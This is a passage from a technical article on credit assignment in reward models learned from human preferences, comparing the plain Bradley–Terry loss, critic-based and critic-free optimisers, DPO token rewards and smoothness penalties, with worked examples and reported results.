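# Regularising reward models learned from human preferences so that credit is spread across a trajectory

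## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what the comparisons leave open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's attempts and pick the better one in each. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to score attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its attempts score highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it became famous through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as the dominant part of the stage in which developers fit a language model to human preferences.

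Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in a hundred small movements, and a person prefers this attempt to another. Their choice does not show which movements made the attempt better. Working out how much each step contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment, and comparisons of whole attempts leave it largely open. Some researchers therefore add a term to the reward model's training loss, or a rule for dividing its score, that spreads the reward over the steps in a chosen way. The added term is a regulariser, which favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers disagree about whether reward models need a regulariser and about which one to use.

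### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory that a person judges. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

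The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after that action minus V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so they depend on accurate advantage estimates. Estimating advantages is easier when the reward is dense, meaning that it arrives at many or all steps. When the reward arrives only at the end, the algorithm needs many trajectories to find out which early actions tend to lead to it.

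### Step rewards and final scores

The two main uses of RLHF handle steps differently. In simulated control, the standard design goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its reward model takes the observation and action at a single step and outputs a reward for that step. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. To predict the choice, the researchers summed the step rewards over each clip and compared the sums. They did not discount rewards within a clip, and noted that this could be read as modelling a person who does not care when in the clip things happen. The agent then trained on the model's reward at every step.

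In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small added layer that converts its internal representation of the last token into a single score for the whole response. Lambert points out that RLHF for language models commonly treats a complete response as a single action and sets γ to 1. If each token is treated as a separate action, the last token receives the score and every earlier token receives zero, apart from a penalty that many implementations apply for drifting from the starting model.

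| | Simulated control | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One step | one action of the robot or game player | one token |
| Output of the reward model | a reward for each step | one score for the whole response |
| Quantities that the loss compares | sums of step rewards over two segments | final scores of two responses to one prompt |
| What the agent receives | a reward at every step | the score at the last token, zero before it |

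A language model's training algorithm may still give different tokens different credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a separate value function and uses it to compute an advantage for each token. Simpler algorithms without a value function give every token in the response the same advantage. Both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows can thus assign credit, and part of the later disagreement is about which of them should.

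### The Bradley–Terry loss

Both settings turn scores into predicted choices with a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i ≻ j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. Writing pᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) removes the restriction. For two segments or responses A and B with total scores R(A) and R(B), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp R(A) gives

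P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. In control, R(A) is the sum of the step rewards in segment A. In a language model it is the score at the last token. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one player beats the other.

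Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and maximising that sum is the same as minimising its negative. With μ = 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if the person preferred B and ½ for a tie, the loss on one comparison is

L = −μ log P(A ≻ B) − (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A).

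When A is clearly preferred, the loss reduces to −log σ(R(A) − R(B)). It is 0.693 when the scores are equal, 0.127 when the preferred segment scores 2 higher, and 2.127 when it scores 2 lower. This plain preference loss is a cross-entropy on comparisons and has no term for how reward is distributed within a sequence.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to both totals changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean, noting that the data left the rewards' position "underdetermined". They regularised the network by averaging several reward models, penalising large weights and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but none of these measures addressed how reward is distributed within a clip.

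### Three rewards with the same loss

Take a segment in which a robot arm reaches for a cup, grips it and lifts it. A person prefers it to another segment, made up of other movements, that has a return of 1. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred segment a return of 3. It can do this in many ways, for instance:

- an early reward of (3, 0, 0), all of it for reaching;
- an even reward of (1, 1, 1);
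- a late reward of (0, 0, 3), all of it for lifting.

The difference in return is 2 under all three rewards, so whichever one the model has learned, the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of any one step in the preferred segment is −(1 − 0.88) = −0.12. It is the same for reaching, gripping and lifting, so it doesn't favour any of the three rewards either.

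On new trajectories the three come apart. The table below assumes that every step outside the original segment earns nothing.

| New trajectory | Early reward | Even reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the cup and stops | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The arm reaches and grips, but does not lift | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The cup starts in the gripper and the arm lifts it | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that trains on the early reward gains nothing from gripping or lifting. If the arm can withdraw and reach again, it can collect another 3 each time without picking up the cup. The late reward credits the act the person presumably cared about, but an untrained agent receives no reward until it happens to complete a lift. The even reward gives the agent something to gain at each stage, and less incentive to reach repeatedly than the early reward does.

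One more comparison could distinguish the three rewards. The person would choose between an arm that reaches and then stops, and an arm that lifts the cup already in its gripper. If the person picks the lift, the loss on this pair is 3.05 for the early reward, 0.69 for the even one and 0.05 for the late one. The ambiguity is therefore partly due to missing data, and a large and varied enough set of comparisons would remove much of it.

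The same three possibilities exist in a language model. The partial score is the model's output on a response cut off at a given token. For a three-token response with a final score of 3, partial scores of (3, 3, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 3) all give the same loss, because the plain loss uses only the last one. The increments, or changes from one token to the next starting from zero, are (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) respectively.

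Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved more generally that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on full sequences may assign any value to a partial one. This matters because some methods use partial scores to steer a language model as it writes. If the partial scores are all zero until the end, the steering affects only the last token. The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network is more constrained because it computes every partial score with the same weights as the final one.

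In practice, though, sharing weights does not seem to help much. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and checked how often they ranked the preferred response higher. They were right 84% to 94% of the time at the last token, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through the responses, where guessing gives 50%. Half a response contains less evidence than a whole one, but it contained enough to do better than this, since for each of the seven models at least one other training method reached more than 70% at the halfway point on the same data.

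### Few labels, and what "sparse" means

A learned reward can be dense even when the feedback behind it is sparse. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) points out that in control tasks the reward model outputs a number at every step, but the human judgement comes only after the whole segment. Each judgement provides one bit per pair, or slightly more if the person may declare a tie. For two responses of 500 tokens each, the label provides a single bit about all thousand tokens together.

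Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average, or between half an hour and five hours per task. For a robotics task, the comparisons provide about 700 bits, which is little information for determining a reward function over every position and movement of a robot.

Christiano and colleagues tried asking people about single steps instead of longer clips on the robotics tasks, and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short one. A longer segment therefore makes each human answer more useful but leaves more steps to divide the credit among.

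Verma and Metcalf's central argument is that with few labels, the choice among reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary. A model may get the returns right on the segments people compared but distribute the reward wrongly within them, and such a model makes errors on segments nobody compared. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, encounter a related ambiguity when they correct a hand-written reward function with human comparisons. If the function ranks a pair of trajectories incorrectly, one can raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower that of the other, and the label doesn't determine which.

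Language models have the same shortage of comparisons on a larger scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot arenas. The classical Bradley–Terry model suits an arena, where the task is to rank a set of competing chatbots. In reward modelling, the comparisons are extremely sparse, and the model must also predict scores for prompts and responses that no one has judged.

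Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that even with infinite data, several reward functions can agree with all possible comparisons. Whether this is a problem depends on how the reward function is used. If they all lead to the same best policy, it makes no difference which one training finds. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes a reward function without changing the best policy.

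Other differences can change which action is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small decision problems in which two reward functions produce the same preferences over segments but have different optimal actions. For example, a ranking of single steps may show that step X is better than step Y, but not by how much. If X is worth 3, taking X once is better than taking Y twice when Y is worth 1, but not when Y is worth 2. People's inconsistency can help distinguish these cases, because under the Bradley–Terry model they would choose X over Y 88% of the time when Y is worth 1 and 73% of the time when it is worth 2. But measuring that frequency requires asking about similar pairs many times, which a small budget of labels rules out.

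### Reasons for adding a term, and the rival views

The most common reason for adding a regularisation term is to reduce the number of preference labels needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe large sets of human preferences as often prohibitively costly, and Verma and Metcalf aim to show that guidance on where the reward belongs can replace some of them. A second aim is faster policy learning, since an agent that receives credit near the step that earned it should need fewer attempts. A third is better generalisation, because a reward model can fit all its labels and still mislead on new behaviour. For language models, Nikulkov also wants readable scores. If a reward model is supposed to penalise unsafe content, its score should drop where that content appears, and a developer who sees it drop elsewhere has found a fault. A reward model can meet one of these aims without meeting the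 others, so one with readable scores may not train an agent any faster.

Researchers disagree about whether and how to fill this gap. Some think the plain preference loss is enough, because comparisons of many different segments, together with the reinforcement learning algorithm, assign credit to the right steps. Others think neighbouring steps should receive similar scores, and usually add a smoothness penalty, which tends to spread the reward evenly. Nikulkov argues that every partial score should predict the final score. Verma and Metcalf argue that the reward should follow the importance of each step, which they estimate with a separate model. Another option is to train the reward model as usual and divide its score among the tokens afterwards.

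## The view that the plain preference loss is enough

The plain preference loss has worked well in control tasks. Christiano and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks, where agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave some reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

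With the plain preference loss, each comparison changes the reward of every step in a clip by the same amount, but the model can still learn to reward some steps more than others because similar steps occur in many clips. If gripping a cup occurs mostly in clips that people prefer, its reward keeps rising, while the changes to a movement that is equally common in good and bad clips largely cancel. Reaching for the cup also gains some reward if a successful grip tends to follow within the same clip. This effect extends back a second or two, about the length of a clip.

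The raters did some of the credit assignment themselves. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that learns from the game's own score struggles because random driving seldom gets it past another car. The raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing. With the same kind of algorithm, the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score.

The method depended on fresh comparisons throughout training, as well as ordinary regularisation. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The remedy was to keep asking people about the agent's new behaviour, as a defender of the plain loss would recommend.

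Still, these results show only that the plain loss can be enough. The researchers did not compare it with a loss that controls how reward is distributed across a trajectory, and the true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of positions and velocities. In the Atari games, which were harder, the agents improved on Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched those trained on the true reward, and on Qbert the agent trained on human feedback failed to beat the first level.

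### How the optimiser spreads a final score

For a language model, PPO can spread the final score backwards with its value function, often called the critic, which predicts that score from the text so far. Starting with an untrained critic, training moves the prediction just before the last token towards the score the response received. It also moves each earlier prediction towards the one after it, so that eventually even the predictions at the start of a response reflect the scores such responses tend to receive.

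Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the usual way of turning these predictions into credit. Let sₜ be the text before token t and rₜ the reward for that token. The surprise at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is positive if things look better after the token than the critic expected. The estimated advantage adds later surprises with shrinking weights:

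Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the estimate looks.

For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney, no, it's Canberra". If each word is one token, γ is 1, and the reward model gives the full response 0.8, the first three tokens receive no reward.

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Â at λ = 0 | Â at λ = 0.95 | Â at λ = 1 |
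|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| it's | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.8 (the score) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With λ at 0, each token's credit is the change in the critic's prediction, so "Sydney" is rightly penalised. With λ at 1, the credit is the final score minus the prediction before the token, and "Sydney" gets slightly positive credit because this response recovered. If the critic is right, though, responses that begin with "Sydney" score 0.1 on average, so the token's average credit at λ = 1 is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, the same as at λ = 0.

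The choice of λ therefore trades noise against dependence on the critic. At λ = 1 the estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it varies a lot from one response to the next. Lower values reduce the noise but allow the critic's errors to bias the estimate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more data averages out noise but can't correct bias.

They also point out that δₜ is the original reward after potential-based shaping, with the critic as the potential function. PPO thus already has a dense signal, and a defender of the plain loss can argue that training a reward model to provide another duplicates the critic's job. The weak point of this argument is its reliance on the critic. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that researchers still debate how good PPO's learned token-level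 predictions are.

### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

Some popular algorithms have no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each response's score, rescales the result and gives every token in a response the same credit. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that even this approach handles token-level rewards correctly on average.

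The proof assumes that each token has an unknown true reward, that the score of a response is the discounted sum of these rewards, and that the responses come from the policy being trained. For simplicity, we set the discount factor γ to 1, so a response with tokens w₁ to w_T has the score R = r₁ + … + r_T. We write π(wₜ) for the probability of each token given the text before it. The proof has four steps.

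1. The gradient of the expected return J is ∇J = E Σₜ Qₜ ∇log π(wₜ), where Qₜ is the expected sum of rewards from token t onwards.
2. Adding to Qₜ any quantity c that depends only on the text before token t leaves this expectation unchanged. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so their changes cancel and E[c ∇log π(wₜ)] = 0.
3. Let c be the reward already earned, r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁. Then c + Qₜ is the expected score of the whole response given its first t tokens, and the individual rewards no longer appear.
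4. The score of the one response actually sampled is an unbiased estimate of that expectation, which gives ∇J = E Σₜ R ∇log π(wₜ).

The last formula multiplies every token's term by the same score, but its average is correct no matter how the true reward is divided among the tokens. He et al. conclude that developers can focus on improving the reward model's score for the whole response.

The mathematics in the paper by He and colleagues is correct, but much of it is older. Schulman and colleagues had already listed the total reward of a trajectory as one of several valid multipliers in the policy gradient, and they trace unbiased estimates of this kind to work from 1992. The application to unknown token rewards comes from He and colleagues, who also define "token-level modeling" as having an unbiased gradient, so an algorithm qualifies even if it gives every token identical credit. Their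 extension to algorithms with a critic uses exact values, but real critics are approximate. At the values of λ they give as typical, 0.9 to 0.95, an inaccurate critic makes the gradient biased.

A more important limit is that the theorem takes the score as given. It shows that dividing a fixed score among tokens leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it does not show that the reward model scores new responses correctly. The early, even and late rewards for picking up a cup gave the same return on the clip people had judged but different returns on new trajectories. A regulariser could make the returns on new trajectories more accurate, which the theorem does not address.

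For language models, the theorem resolves one concern. Rashid and colleagues proved that the plain loss allows any partial scores, but these do no direct harm if the optimiser uses only the score of the complete response.

### Noise and sample size

An unbiased estimate is correct in expectation, but its average over a few hundred samples can still be far off. Suppose a response has 101 tokens, and at each position the policy chooses with equal probability between a good token worth +1 and a bad one worth −1. The choices are independent, the score is the sum of the token values, and each position has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing the good token. The correct gradient of the expected score with respect to each parameter is ½.

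An estimate that uses only the token's own reward gives exactly ½ every time. An estimate that uses the whole score also averages ½, but the other 100 tokens add noise with a standard deviation of √100/2 = 5, ten times the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient takes 10,000 responses. With 1,001 tokens it takes 100,000 responses, so the number needed grows in proportion to response length.

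The example is the best case for token rewards, since no token changes the value of a later one. It also favours a good critic. An exact critic would predict the sum of the token values so far, so each surprise would equal the token's own value. At λ = 0 the noise would then vanish, even though the reward still arrives at the end. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a critic can learn accurate predictions in reasonable time.

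He and colleagues concede part of this. They acknowledge that using one response's score for the expectation in the third step introduces a clear margin of error. They expect PPO to produce smoother gradients than GRPO in reasoning tasks, because good and bad partial answers require very different predictions. They also accept that turning response-level rewards into precise token-level ones may help training in practice. Their own algorithm generates several continuations from chosen points in a response and credits the text between two points with the change in average score. It needs no critic but requires much more generation, and they have not yet tested it.

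How much this matters probably depends mainly on length. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter trajectories. The survey gives a typical length of about 500 tokens for a response in early RLHF, compared with 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard mathematics problem and often over 100,000 for an agent that uses tools over many turns. The case for a single final score is much stronger for short responses.

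### Token and segment rewards inside the preference loss

A language reward model can also produce dense rewards without any penalty if it must compute its score from them, as reward models in control do. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to give each token a reward between 0 and 1. They combined these rewards into one score per response and fitted the scores to rankings of several responses, using a loss that reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss when there are two responses.

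Adding up the rewards, as in control, favours long responses. Twenty tokens at 0.4 each make 8, while ten better tokens at 0.6 make only 6. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried an average, a soft minimum and a soft maximum. For a response of T tokens the average and the soft maximum are

average = (C/T) Σₜ rₜ,  soft maximum = Cβ log Σₜ exp(rₜ/β),

where C is the mean length of the responses under comparison and β controls how closely the second formula follows the single highest reward.

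Even without a penalty, these choices partly act as a regulariser, because each builds in an assumption about where reward belongs. Under the average, a comparison changes the reward of every token in a response by the same amount. Under the soft maximum, the change is proportional to exp(rₜ/β), so tokens that already score highly receive most of it.

The best assumption depended on the task. For summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles, the average scored 40.94 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 40.70 for the sum and 39.98 for the soft maximum. For five-token prompts that steer a text classifier, the soft maximum scored highest on two of three datasets, but by less than the variation between runs. The preferences in both tasks came from an automatic metric, so neither experiment tested human judgements.

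When Yang and colleagues also replaced the token rewards with a single reward for the whole sequence, most of the advantage over other methods disappeared and the results became less stable. This is evidence against relying on a final score alone, but their simple training methods had no critic that could have spread that score across the tokens.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, ran a stricter test with PPO, which has a critic. They thought single tokens were too small to judge, since many are only parts of words. They started a new segment wherever the language model was sufficiently uncertain about the next token, and trained a reward model so that its average reward over the segments predicted people's choices. During PPO, they split each segment's reward equally among its tokens. The table shows the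 percentage of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the answer from Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

| Reward during PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 18.89 | 25.1 |
| One score for the whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 |
| A reward for each sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 |
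| A reward for each token | 27.82 | 27.2 |
| A reward for each piece of text | 31.05 | 34.0 |
| The piece-by-piece model, averaged into one final score | 27.15 | 30.9 |
| The whole-response model, used to score each piece | 14.39 | 11.1 |

The piece-by-piece reward model was no better than an ordinary one when it supplied a single final score, so its advantage seems to come from where in the text the reward arrived. In the last row, using an ordinary reward model to score pieces of text made the language model worse than it was before training, as one would expect if the plain loss does not constrain partial scores.

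However, the gain depended on how Yin and colleagues rescaled the rewards. PPO needs rewards on a stable scale, so they adjusted each one according to its position in the response. With the three simpler treatments they tried, models trained on the piece-by-piece rewards scored between 17.34 and 20.30 on AlpacaEval 2, well below the model trained on the ordinary final score, and did no better than that model on Arena-Hard.

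Rewarding individual tokens gave mixed results on Phi3-mini but worked better elsewhere. In an update to their paper, Yang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 49.3% on Arena-Hard when trained with token rewards, compared with 36.6% when trained with one score per response. These experiments support the claim that useful dense rewards need no penalty, though they weaken the claim that PPO needs only a final score and a critic.

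### Rewards from log-probability ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. It defines the reward of a response y by how much more probable the trained model π makes it than the starting model π_ref does:

R(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β is now a constant that sets the scale. The Bradley–Terry loss then compares these rewards as usual. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

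R(y) = Σₜ β log(π(wₜ)/π_ref(wₜ)).

Each token therefore has its own reward. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 gets a reward of 0.04, and one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 gets a reward of −0.07.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, worked out what these token rewards mean, and *2D-DPO* (2024) goes through the derivation step by step. Suppose π* is the best possible policy for some token rewards rₜ, given a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, and V* is its value function with that penalty included. Then

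β log(π*(wₜ)/π_ref(wₜ)) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ).

Summing the terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V*(s₁). Since V*(s₁) depends only on the prompt, it also cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

The right-hand side has the same form as the critic's temporal-difference error δₜ with γ = 1. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore credit each token with its reward plus the resulting change in expected future reward, without a separate critic.

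The model's form also restricts how it can place reward. An ordinary reward model can change its partial scores without affecting the loss, but a language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. If the data determined the probability of every complete response, they would also determine the probability of every token. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so which tokens receive credit still depends on how the network generalises. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) claims only that DPO models can direct reward to key tokens to some extent.

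Some methods feed these log-ratios to PPO as token rewards. They assume that labels on whole responses can teach reliable token rewards, an assumption He et al. regard as largely heuristic. He et al. also ask whether the reported gains come from better credit assignment or from the extra information in a second trained model. A fair comparison would add the DPO model's total score to the final reward in one run and spread it over the tokens in another.

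ImplicitPRM uses the same log-ratio to obtain a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, from labels on complete responses alone. When Nikulkov trained it on ordinary preference data, it picked the better response from the first half 74% to 80% of the time. That was far more often than ordinary reward models did, although on the largest models it fell behind his regularised one. Its token rewards are built in, but its final score on complete responses was right 78% to 84% of the time, less often than the ordinary reward model's at every size.

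## The view that neighbouring steps should receive similar scores

A tenth of a second after a robot arm touches a cup, the arm and the cup are in almost the same position as before. If a learned reward jumps between two such moments, the jump is more likely to come from noise in the network than from anything the person saw. Some researchers therefore add a smoothness penalty to the plain preference loss. A simple version is

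L = L_pref + λ Σₜ (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)²,

where L_pref is the plain preference loss, rₜ is the reward at step t and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the penalty does on its own

Suppose the comparisons determine the return G of a T-step segment but nothing else about its rewards. The penalty is a sum of squared differences between neighbouring rewards, so it is zero only when all the rewards are equal. Since they add up to G, each must be G/T. The preference loss is the same however the model divides G, so even a tiny λ selects this solution. In the cup example, the penalty is 0 for the even reward (1, 1, 1) and 9 for both the early reward (3, 0, 0) and the late one (0, 0, 3).

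Absolute and squared penalties are both smallest when neighbouring steps receive equal rewards, but they differ when the reward has to change. If it has to rise from 0 to 3, a single jump gives a squared penalty of 9 and an absolute penalty of 3, while three rises of 1 give a penalty of 3 under both. Squaring therefore encourages a gradual rise, whereas the absolute penalty is the same either way.

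Other penalties use second differences, rₜ₊₂ − 2rₜ₊₁ + rₜ, which measure how much the slope changes. These are zero on any straight line, so the penalty permits

rₜ = G/T + b(t − (T + 1)/2)

for every slope b, with t running from 1 to T. For the cup this includes (1, 1, 1), but also (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). A second-difference penalty alone therefore leaves open whether early or late steps get most of the reward.

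A first-difference penalty is a prior in favour of even spreading, and labels can outweigh it if they contain evidence about single steps. Overlapping segments provide such evidence. Suppose a person also compares the end of the attempt (gripping and lifting) with its beginning (reaching and gripping), and prefers the end. Gripping occurs in both and cancels, so the predicted choice depends only on d, the reward for lifting minus the reward for reaching. The squared penalty is smallest when the reward for gripping lies midway between the other two, which makes it d²/2. Training on this comparison then minimises

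log(1 + e^(−d)) + λd²/2.

Suppose the return stays at 3. When λ is 1, the minimum is at d = 0.40 and the three rewards are (0.8, 1, 1.2). When λ is 0.1, the minimum is at d = 1.63 and the rewards are (0.2, 1, 1.8). When λ is 0.01, the minimum is at d = 3.36 and the rewards are (−0.7, 1, 2.7). The choice of λ matters a lot where the labels contain information about single steps, and hardly at all where they don't.

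Credit also cannot be spread exactly evenly when a good and a bad attempt begin with the same state and action. A reward model gives that shared first step the same reward in both attempts, so if rewards were constant along each attempt, they would be the same in both, and the model could not distinguish the two. Instead, the rewards start equal and diverge gradually. For example, if other data fix the first reward of a three-step attempt at 0 and its return at 3, the squared penalty on differences between neighbouring rewards is smallest when the rewards are 0, 1.2 and 1.8.

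### Smoothness penalties in control

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used the squared version of the penalty. Their reward model learns from comparisons and from demonstrations of good or bad behaviour. They averaged the squared differences over full trajectories, not just the short fragments in the comparisons, so the penalty also covers steps that nobody judged. They tested the method on four simulated tasks, using a program in place of human judges and 16 random seeds per condition. On Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, their method achieved an average final score of 5,650 using comparisons and good demonstrations, compared with 1,540 for the best version of any rival method.

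Brown and colleagues write that the smoothness penalty makes rewards easier for an agent to learn from and that it works well in their experience, but they don't report any run without it. Their method also differs from its rivals in how it handles demonstrations and when it stops training the reward model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the penalty.

A different reason for the penalty comes from Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, who trained a reward model for robot boats that play capture the flag. The games were long, so the researchers kept only one state in every 40 for training. The preference loss can't adjust the reward of a state it never sees, and they added smoothness to compensate. For a pair of trajectories, their added term is

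10 × (average |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|) + 20 × (average |rₜ₊₂ − 2rₜ₊₁ + rₜ|).

These weights have a mild effect despite their size, because the term averages over all the states while the preference loss compares summed rewards. A full game of 750 seconds leaves about 190 states. If the reward rises by 1 halfway through one of the games and stays there, the penalty increases by about 0.13 and that game's return by about 94. Labels that favour such a rise can therefore easily outweigh the penalty.

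Crowley and colleagues generated the comparisons from 50 human demonstrations instead of asking people to make them. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, added increasing amounts of random noise to its choices, and assumed that noisier games were worse. They discarded pairs in which the final score contradicted this assumption. The resulting reward tracked the true result of unseen games much more closely than the one learned by D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks trajectories by noise.

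They tested the smoothness penalty by removing it, but the evidence is a plot of the learned reward during one game. They conclude from the plot that the parts of their method, including the penalty, make the reward less noisy and better at following progress. They did not compare agents trained with and without the penalty. The imitation policy won 99 of 100 simulated games, then won one, lost one and drew one with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. It had not been trained on the learned reward, so those games are not evidence for the smoothness penalty.

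Only one of the three control studies measured how leaving out the penalty affects a trained agent. In that study, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated vehicle's off-road drives to a goal. People also gave reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and some versions of the reward model learned to predict these reasons. The researchers added the average of rₜ² and the average of (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)² to the preference loss. They then trained the vehicle on a hand-written task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward.

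| Training of the reward model | Success at 0.1 (%) | Chosen by annotators at 0.1 (%) | Success at 0.2 (%) | Chosen by annotators at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| Preferences and penalties | 75.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Preferences, reasons and penalties | 78.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Success means reaching the goal without a collision. Three annotators compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The penalties improved both measures in all four comparisons, although the smallest gain in the annotators' choices was under two points. Without penalties or reasons, the learned reward did no better than the task reward alone, under which the vehicle succeeded 67.5% of the time.

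Nayak and colleagues removed both penalties together, and the magnitude penalty can spread reward too. If the rewards have to add up to G, the sum of their squares is also smallest when each is G/T. Unlike the smoothness penalty, the magnitude penalty also shrinks the total and ignores the order of the rewards, so (3, 0, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0) receive the same penalty. Nayak and colleagues also discount the rewards within a clip with a discount factor of 0.9, so the magnitude penalty alone would give a step only 35% as much reward as the step ten places earlier. The experiment is therefore good evidence for regularising the reward in some way, but weaker evidence for smoothness.

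*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies reward models built on vision-language models, which take both images and text, and includes a prior that rewards should be consistent over time. A wider time window makes the prior stronger. Wider windows tended to do better in both test environments, which hints that a stronger prior helps, though the results average only two seeds.

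### From step rewards to partial scores

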